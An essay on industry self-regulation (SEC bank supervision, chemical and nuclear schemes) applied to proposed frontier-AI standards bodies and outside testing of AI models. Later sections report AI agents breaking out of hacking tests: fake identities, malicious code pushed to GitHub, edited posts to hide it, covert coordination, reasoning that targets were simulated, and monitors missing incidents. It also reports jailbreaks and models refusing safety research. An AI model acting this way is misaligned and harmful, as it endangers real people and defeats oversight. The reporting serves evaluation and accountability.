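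Members had to report a capital ratio calculated under international standards, and to warn the SEC if it was likely to fall below 10%. They also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans. SEC staff monitored each bank in teams of three, mainly through meetings and the banks' own reports. A separate office of seven people inspected the five banks, which had combined assets of more than $4 trillion.

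The SEC admitted four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before it had finished inspecting them. In March 2007 it began moving responsibility for inspections from one division to another, and the new inspectors completed no inspections in the next 18 months.

SEC staff knew before Bear Stearns joined the scheme that the bank's holdings of mortgage securities exceeded its own internal limits. They later learned that its risk managers were short-staffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and sat so close to the traders that their independence was doubtful. The inspector general found that the staff made no effort to limit the bank's mortgage holdings or its borrowing, and missed opportunities to push it to fix its risk management.

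A bank's good standing in the scheme gave investors almost no indication of whether it would survive 2008. Bear Stearns was meeting the scheme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed in the week of 10 March. The rules assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral, but lenders refused to make even those loans. By late September, Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to supervision by the Federal Reserve.

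The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then ended the scheme. In his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw whenever they liked reduced the SEC staff's authority over them. The staff had also complained to the inspector general that this freedom caused tension whenever the SEC wanted stricter requirements.

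That explanation is plausible, but it also suited Cox because it shifted blame from the SEC to Congress. The SEC's compulsory reviews of Bear Stearns went badly too. SEC reviewers took seven and a half months to ask about the risky "subprime" mortgages in the bank's 2006 annual report, which the law required it to file. Bear Stearns answered more than three months after the first deadline, and the SEC finished reviewing the answer in April 2008, after the bank had collapsed. Citigroup was under the Federal Reserve's compulsory supervision throughout, and the government still had to rescue it in November 2008.

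The SEC division that ran the scheme called the inspector general's report "fundamentally flawed". Its managers complained that the outside expert had spent only three hours with their staff, though they accepted most of the recommendations. They compared the scheme to a ten-foot levee hit by a fifteen-foot surge, when international standards called for only eight feet. Erik Sirri, the division's director, told senators in 2009 that no parent company's liquidity pool could withstand a run on the bank, according to ThinkAdvisor (2009). This is a fair defence of the liquidity rule, since almost nobody had planned for such a run, but it doesn't explain why the staff failed to act on known problems or complete any inspections. The inspector general did not claim that weak supervision had caused the collapse.

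### Did the scheme raise the banks' borrowing?

Critics have often gone further and said that the scheme itself let the banks borrow recklessly. Bear Stearns had assets of about 33 times its capital, so a fall of about 3% in their value would have wiped out the capital. ProPublica reported in 2008 that the SEC had exempted the banks from limits on debt and that their debt then soared. Coffee (2009), a Columbia law professor, told a Senate committee that the SEC had let the banks set their own leverage limits by designing their own risk models.

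The SEC did not remove a cap on these banks' debt, as the usual version of this story says. SEC staff pointed out in their reply to the inspector general that the old rule, which limited debt to 12 or 15 times capital, applied to brokerages and not to their parent companies, and that most large brokerages had long used a different calculation to which the limit didn't apply. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth* (2012), drawing on an article by the journalist Bethany McLean, also notes that the banks' leverage was as high in 1997 and 1998 as just before the crisis. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009) that three of four of these banks it had examined had assets of at least 28 times their capital at the end of 1998, more than at the end of 2006.

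The scheme could still have had some effect on leverage. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) explains that a bank whose brokerage needed less capital could use the surplus to expand its other businesses without raising new money. The author thinks the effect on leverage was perhaps not large. So the better-supported criticism is that the scheme did not restrain borrowing. It set no limit on leverage, and supervisors who knew that Bear Stearns had borrowed heavily didn't ask it to borrow less.

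### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Canada's chemical trade association responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the code in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies hoped to regain public trust and prevent stricter laws.

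Members promised to follow codes of management practice in areas such as preventing pollution and running chemical processes safely. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which did not require independent certification until the 2000s. A member that fell behind could expect advice and some pressure from other companies, but it would not be fined.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced its members' emissions. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. For each year from 1987 to 1996, they compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and type of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same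 business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly.

Comparisons like this are difficult because companies choose whether to join. A company might sign up because it expects its pollution to rise and wants protection from criticism, which would make the scheme look worse than it was. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It predicted each plant's membership from the characteristics of the same company's other plants, and used only the predicted membership to estimate the scheme's effect. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to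 nearly four years of that decline.

The same two economists found the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they applied the same method to 2,963 plants over the same years. Membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants each year, or 69%, which implies a fall from roughly 4.3 to 1.3.

A likely reason for the difference is who gets hurt. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, destroy its equipment and stop production for months, while people living downwind bear most of the harm from steady emissions. Companies therefore had a much stronger reason to use what the scheme taught them about explosions than what it taught them about emissions.

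Both results depend on the assumption that a company's other plants affect a given plant only through membership, which may not hold. A company that owns several dangerous plants might spend more on safety everywhere, with or without Responsible Care, and the method would attribute that improvement to the scheme. New federal rules on process safety in 1992 also reduced accidents, but they covered both members and non-members, so they don't easily account for a gap between the two. Emissions fell a great deal among non-members too, which weakens the industry's usual defence that members' emissions fell.

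### Performance Track

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the National Environmental Performance Track in 2000 for facilities that did more than the law required. A facility could apply if it had a good compliance record and a formal system for managing its effects on the environment. It also had to set goals, usually four, that went beyond its legal duties. In return it got public praise, access to senior officials and a low priority for routine inspections. Some members could also file less paperwork or store hazardous waste for longer.

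Each member reported its own progress once a year. EPA staff visited some members, and the agency could remove a facility that seriously broke the law or didn't report. It didn't penalize members just for missing a goal, which is understandable, since a facility that expects punishment for missing an ambitious goal will choose an easy one.

In 2007 the EPA's inspector general sampled 30 members and found that only two had met all their commitments. The others may still have met many of theirs. If every member had four goals and an even chance of meeting each one, about two in 30 would meet all four. Most of the sampled members also had better records on compliance and toxic releases than the average for their industries. But some had worse records, and the inspector general thought these members weakened the value of the label. He also found that the EPA had no good way to tell whether the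 programme was achieving anything.

Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied the programme for years and published their assessment in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014). They surveyed facilities and compared individual members with similar plants that hadn't joined. They found little sign that members performed better, although EPA officials had described them as top environmental performers. Members differed from non-members more clearly in having managers who were keener on contact with government and the local community, so the programme had selected factories that liked recognition.

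The EPA added up the savings in water, energy and waste that members reported, and presented the totals as the programme's achievements. But a factory that was going to replace an old boiler anyway could list the energy savings as a goal, so nobody could tell from the totals how much the programme had saved. The EPA closed the programme in 2009.

Performance Track's defenders could fairly reply that it cost little and probably did little harm. It is also the least clear of the three failures, because the public could learn something about a facility's record from its membership, though much less than the EPA claimed. The program's main weakness was the rewards it offered. They were small, because the agency couldn't excuse members from important legal duties, and few factories would have done anything expensive to earn them. The most useful reward, fewer inspections, also left the agency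 knowing less about the facilities it was praising.

### The nuclear institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after operators misread what was happening. A similar fault had occurred at another American plant 18 months earlier, but the lessons hadn't reached them. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

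The political scientist Joseph Rees explains why in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power across the country, so each company's investment depended on the worst-run plant in the industry. The law also requires every American reactor operator to help cover damages from an accident that exceed the plant's own insurance.

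INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies to each plant about every two years. They stay for around two weeks, watch operators at work, and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it has shown them to the chief executives of all the companies together at an annual meeting. Rees describes how uncomfortable this was for the executives at the bottom of the list, who had to face people whose businesses they were putting at risk.

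INPO is an industry body funded by its members, but no plant chooses or pays its own inspectors. A bad grade also costs a plant money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers grades when it sets premiums. The insurer, which the operating companies own, requires INPO membership.

INPO has a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees calls the "gorilla in the closet". The NRC has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a reactor down.

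#### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of the system came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's inspectors repeatedly criticised the plant in the 1980s. The company's managers promised improvements but did not do enough, despite years of private pressure. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

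The company then drew up a recovery plan that put most of the blame on the plant's staff. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company an assessment that called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and held the company's senior management responsible. The chief executive and the president both left soon afterwards. The plant restarted in 1989 under new managers.

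This case offers evidence both for and against self-regulation. Peer pressure alone did not work, and operators slept at the controls of a plant that INPO already knew was badly run. But the NRC's order didn't remove the executives either. INPO could identify the underlying problem because it had watched the company's management for years. By then the company was losing money every day the plant stood idle, so it had to listen.

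#### How much safer the plants became

American reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980, but by the early 1990s the typical reactor had one or two a year. Such shutdowns usually mean that equipment has failed or someone has made a mistake. The plants also ran for a much larger share of the time, so the decline didn't come simply from operating less.

Not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and their reactors matured. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as the chemical studies did. Rees's evidence that INPO itself mattered comes mostly from interviews and from cases like Peach Bottom. These are good evidence of how the institute worked, but they can't show how large its effect was.

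INPO's reviews missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had done no better. It had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until February 2002, and its inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner financial harm had influenced the decision.

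Critics also object to the secrecy. A campaign group sued for safety reports that INPO had given to the NRC, and lost in 1992. The judges reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if the government released it. The secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from learning its grade, and outsiders have to take INPO's strictness largely on trust.

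### What made the difference

Government agencies ran two of the three schemes that failed, and an industry body ran the one that succeeded. The cases therefore don't support the obvious explanation that only government can police industry.

The schemes differed more clearly in what they rewarded. Investment banks got easier capital rules for joining, and four banks got them before the SEC had finished its checks. Companies got fewer inspections as soon as they were admitted to Performance Track, and chemical companies could advertise their commitment to Responsible Care however much they polluted. Once a company had joined one of these three schemes, it had little more to gain by doing well. But a nuclear operator's insurance premiums and standing with its peers depended on its latest grade.

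Close inspection mattered too. INPO's teams spent two weeks watching people work, and some of the inspectors ran similar plants, while the association behind Responsible Care let members grade themselves. The SEC is the more troubling example, because its monitors noticed many of Bear Stearns' problems but nobody at the agency required the bank to fix them.

At Peach Bottom, that next step required a regulator that could close the plant. The NRC rarely used this power, but having it gave INPO's criticism more weight with a company's directors. A scheme without such a regulator can still work when its members would suffer most of the harm themselves, as the fall in chemical accidents suggests. The threat of another Bhopal gave chemical companies a shared reputation to protect, as nuclear companies had, but it did little to reduce their ordinary emissions. Shared reputation therefore seems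 to help mainly with disasters that make the news.

Four cases can't settle which of these features mattered most, particularly since the nuclear industry had all of them at once.

### A standards body for frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

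The new body would set benchmarks, and models that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body for up to 30 days before release. It would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. On national security, it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

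The proposal quickly won support, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger measure, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on such a body with other developers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

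By late September, according to a report described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies now planned to set up the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it did not get enough support within the administration. The body would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had set out what enforcement powers it would have.

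The table compares both versions with the nuclear institute and with FINRA itself.

| Body | Must companies join? | Who in government stands behind it? | What can happen to a member that fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Not by law, but the industry's insurer requires it | The NRC, which can close a plant | Higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives, closer attention from the NRC |
| FINRA | Yes, to deal with the public as a broker | The SEC, which approves its rules and hears appeals | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |
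| AI body, as Hassabis proposed it in July | No at first; later, frontier models must pass to be released | Federal agencies | Nothing specified at first; later, no release in the United States |
| AI body, as reported in September | No | Nobody | Not set out |

The September version resembles Responsible Care more than FINRA. Brokers obey FINRA because they can't do business without it, but a developer could ignore the new authority and go on selling its model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, thinks outside tests need other measures around them to change what companies do, including a duty to fix the faults testers find and a way to tell affected outsiders about a failed check. The reported plan includes neither. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute supports an industry-wide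 effort on standards but says it does not want to impose requirements.

The July version is better because it ends in a compulsory test, but it doesn't specify who decides when the voluntary stage is over. If developers have a say, the less enthusiastic ones could prolong that stage by continuing to find faults in the tests. Temporary arrangements can last for years, as the SEC's scheme did. Cox asked Congress to make supervision compulsory in the summer of 2008, four years after the scheme began and after Bear Stearns had collapsed. A law making the voluntary tests compulsory after a fixed date, unless Congress decided otherwise, would reduce this risk.

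Hassabis's plan also rewards companies for capability when it should reward them for safety. A company whose model scored well enough on the capability benchmarks would be designated a "Frontier Lab", a title that would carry "significant prestige", before it had shown that the model was safe. The body could easily attach the prestige to passing the safety tests instead, and withdraw it from a company that released a model with known faults.

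If the body starts work in its September form, the chemical studies suggest it will do best on faults that hurt developers themselves, such as models that sabotage a company's own research. It could then truthfully report progress while doing little about models that help a stranger make a pathogen.

### Where the comparisons break down

An AI standards body would be harder to run than the nuclear comparison suggests. Most electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so an operator in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a plant. The official commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for oil drilling, but warned that competition among oil companies would make it harder to share information. AI developers compete even more directly and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model, which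 rules out the peer inspectors who gave INPO much of its skill. An agreement among competitors to delay their products could also break competition law, and the risk is greater for a body without government oversight.

INPO could also risk annoying a member, because dozens of companies paid its dues and none could easily leave. FINRA has thousands of members; it oversaw about 5,000 brokerages in 2008, according to the SEC's inspector general. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic funded the new AI authority equally, it would lose a third of its income when one of them left. Companies that never joined would also be a problem. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, whereas the AI authority might start without Meta or any of the Chinese developers.

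A nuclear plant runs for decades, so an inspector who finds bad habits in the control room can check two years later whether they have changed. AI developers often replace a model within months. INPO also had a fairly clear idea of good practice from the start, because many of its early staff had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme, while AI testers are still working out what a good test is.

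The threat that held the nuclear industry together may be weaker in AI. If a nuclear plant melted down, everyone would know which one, and the public would probably turn against all the others. A major AI disaster that investigators could trace to a model might have the same effect, but many smaller harms would never be traced to any company. Members would therefore suffer only for each other's largest and most visible failures. Lawmakers could give frontier developers a financial reason to want their rivals tested properly by copying the nuclear rule on damages. Every developer would then have to contribute when one company's model caused more harm than that company could pay for.

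AI should be easier to check than a control-room crew in one respect. A tester can save an exact copy of a model and run the same test on it thousands of times, and a second team can repeat the work months later. An inspector can't make a crew repeat a shift, and crews behave better when someone is watching. Newer models also sometimes notice that they are being tested, which removes part of AI's advantage. But a standards body that kept copies and let outsiders rerun its tests could show the public that its approvals were meaningful, which INPO has never been able to do.

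## What collaborative tests of AI models have found and changed

Government testers have found faults in AI models, and developers have fixed some of them quickly. But no public account describes a developer postponing a launch because of what CAISI or UK AISI found. The closest case is probably GPT-5.6. OpenAI held it back from general release for about two weeks in summer 2026 at the US government's request, but accounts of the delay don't mention a failed test.

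### Early tests and fixes

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested the models' abilities in hacking, biology and software development. On the American institute's hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 32.5%, o1 solved 45%, and the best comparison model solved 35%. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's safeguards in most of the American tests. Anthropic still released the model, a decision that was easier to defend when no model seemed able to give an attacker much help. The institutes published their reports about four weeks after Sonnet's launch and two weeks after o1's, and warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

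The tests of 2025 had clearer effects. That September, OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses other software on a customer's behalf. The product's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws harmless, but CAISI's testers found a way round those protections that worked about half the time and would have let an attacker take over a customer's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

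Anthropic published a similar account the same month. The two institutes had repeatedly attacked the filters that protect its Claude models and found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards to stop that class of attack. It also wrote that testers found more complex faults when they had ongoing access and time to learn how the system worked.

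These cases show what collaboration can do, because outsiders with inside information found faults that the companies' own staff had missed. But the companies chose which faults to describe, and none of the fixes required them to give up a launch. The jailbreak fixes are better evidence of the companies' motives than the ChatGPT Agent fix, because most of the people jailbreaks could have harmed were not customers.

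### What CAISI publishes

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but gave no results. Most of the evaluations CAISI has published since it was renamed in June 2025 are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Most of what the public knows about CAISI's tests of its American partners' models comes from the partners.

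CAISI published a blunt report on DeepSeek in autumn 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them and did not risk losing access by publishing the results. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also promotes American industry, so it had an incentive to publicise a Chinese competitor's weaknesses.

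CAISI may be just as blunt with its American partners in private. It has a good reason not to publish a flaw before the developer has fixed it, but that reason is much weaker afterwards. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT Agent shows that a company can describe a repaired flaw in general terms without teaching anyone how to exploit it.

### UK AISI's published tests

UK AISI tested whether models from companies it works with would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage by any of four frontier models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. A company that hopes to use its models for such research would want to know about these refusals before launch.

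A clean result of this kind is hard to interpret. The institute explains in *Investigating models for misalignment* that alignment testers have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is harder than establishing whether it can. One success is enough to demonstrate a hacking ability, but testers can't prove that a model has good intentions, however many times it behaves well.

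The institute's hacking tests are easier to interpret. In April 2026 it examined Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to make generally available. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported further progress on single hacking challenges and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. These results supported Anthropic's stated reason for restricting the model. But Anthropic had announced the restriction before the institute published, and no public evidence suggests that the test prompted it.

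### The July 2026 incident

The institute made its most important finding of 2026 during a routine comparison of a new practice network with an older one. Its staff had seven models attack both networks, in a total of 122 runs. The developers had let the staff switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests. As usual in the institute's hacking tests, the staff had also left internet access on so that the models could download tools. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 the month before, so the findings could not have delayed its launch.

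On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test soon found that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The institute then declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

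UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the model looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

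The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside a sealed environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, so a team that made only five runs would have had about a 69% chance of seeing some misconduct. Most of the serious activity came from one agent. If an attack like the one on GitHub happens once in 43 runs, a team that made 20 runs would have had a 62% chance of missing it. These estimates treat the runs as independent, but they weren't entirely, because some agents used what earlier ones had left online.

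#### Who was at fault

The testers made mistakes too. In some runs they set up the task wrongly, so the model appeared to have no permitted way to solve it. They also didn't tell the models to avoid the open internet or to leave real people alone. The activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days because UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The institute conceded that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

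These mistakes don't explain everything, because the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran it in simulated copies of the original test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, according to UK AISI's accompanying blog post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

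Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced behaviour in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's written reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by saying the model treated the situation as a test.

Anthropic had used a version of that excuse a few months earlier. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic said these were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their targets as simulated. It later found a fourth incident and investigated the first three more thoroughly, for example by rerunning parts of them with altered evidence. Anthropic then concluded that the models had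 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs.

In October both organisations made admissions against their own interests about the UK AISI test. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a phrase that Bot Mutiny also quotes, when it could have blamed the institute's open network. The institute could have blamed the model alone, but it had already published its own errors in August. Their agreement that the model was at fault is therefore fairly strong evidence, although both relied on largely the same records.

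They agreed less about whether newer models are better. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects changes in training explain the improvement. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less, but they more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement over whether the models had improved or had merely noticed the test. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which limits what even a willing review can establish.

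#### What changed afterwards

UK AISI said it was adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that the models can solve each task by permitted means. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. It also said it intended to have METR do an independent review.

Anthropic made changes in response to its own incidents as well as the institute's. Its checks before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, so the company added one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes to the company's security and alignment work over the previous month, including requirements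 that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without hacking safeguards.

Those requirements are sensible because two sets of testers had let models reach real systems. They also give the developer another reason to refuse or delay access, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a security concern was genuine. Testers who keep their own systems secure are in a better position to insist on access.

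### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Government testers mostly examine models, but METR has also examined a developer's arguments that its models are safe. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. On 20 October, METR gave its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

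METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. That reason weakens as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

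The last criticism matters most for anyone relying on the "low" rating, because a method that would probably also rate a high risk as "low" gives little evidence that the risk is low. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted much of the evidence for it, so a headline reporting only the agreement would be misleading.

METR based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its work as "relatively lightweight". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report still can't examine the examples.

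Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. This is some evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism, though the models had already been on sale for months. An unused veto can also influence a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

#### More access and more redaction

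METR's next assessment, done with the wider access that Anthropic announced in October, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup could let models improve faster than people can check them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

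This time Anthropic used its right to redact, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

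Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a safety organisation would not want to help every developer speed up. But the same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic has a business reason for secrecy as well as the safety reason it gives. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

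The October review drew on one document, and nothing was redacted. The November assessment drew on far more material, but most of its best evidence was redacted. Greater access doesn't always lead to more redaction, though. METR had earlier run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions.

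METR's reviews have had a visible effect on Anthropic's documents. METR reviewed a February 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, then reviewed a revised version it received on 3 March. Anthropic similarly revised the risk report that METR had found inadequately supported, and METR published both its original and its updated review. A better-argued report makes mistakes easier to spot, but it doesn't make the model safer. There is no public sign that these reviews changed a model or a launch date.

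### What an investigation costs

Cooperation also affects how much outsiders can examine. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days, coordinating through an unauthorised shared message board. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation lasted six days and covered tens of thousands of agents and more than a thousand transcripts, according to Reed's *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation* (2026).

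Three people could not read all that in six days, so they used AI models to help. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, puts the cost at an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. That would pay for one evaluator for a year, at the salary and overheads assumed earlier for a pooled fund.

A more thorough investigation could cost several times as much. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents. It has also agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. If investigators used credits at the Hugging Face rate of about $67,000 a day, eight weeks would cost about $3.7 million. The real cost may be quite different, since investigators don't use the same amount of computing every day. But few nonprofits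 could pay anything like that without help, and a developer that supplies the credits can limit an investigation by supplying fewer.

Investigators can't avoid the expense by reading all the transcripts themselves. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer examination. One person spending five minutes on each of those, 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 380 years to read them.

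The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident warned that relying on AI could weaken their work. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on records of its own incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. An investigator who uses a developer's model to read that model's records may be misled in the same way.

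### Access and secrecy

The table compares the main tests and reviews. "None known" means that there is no public account of a change or delay, though one may have happened in private.

| Test or review | What the testers could use | What the developer changed | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Unreleased models, for a limited time | None known | None known |
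| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | Fixed two flaws within a business day | None known |
| CAISI and UK AISI on Claude's safeguards, 2025 | Repeated access to the safeguards, some of it before release | Rebuilt part of the safeguards | None known |
| UK AISI on Mythos 5, July 2026 | The model without hacking filters, in 43 runs | Added tests and monitoring | Model already released |
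| METR on misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | None known | Models already released |
| METR on AI research, October 2026 | Wide access to private data | None known | Models already released |

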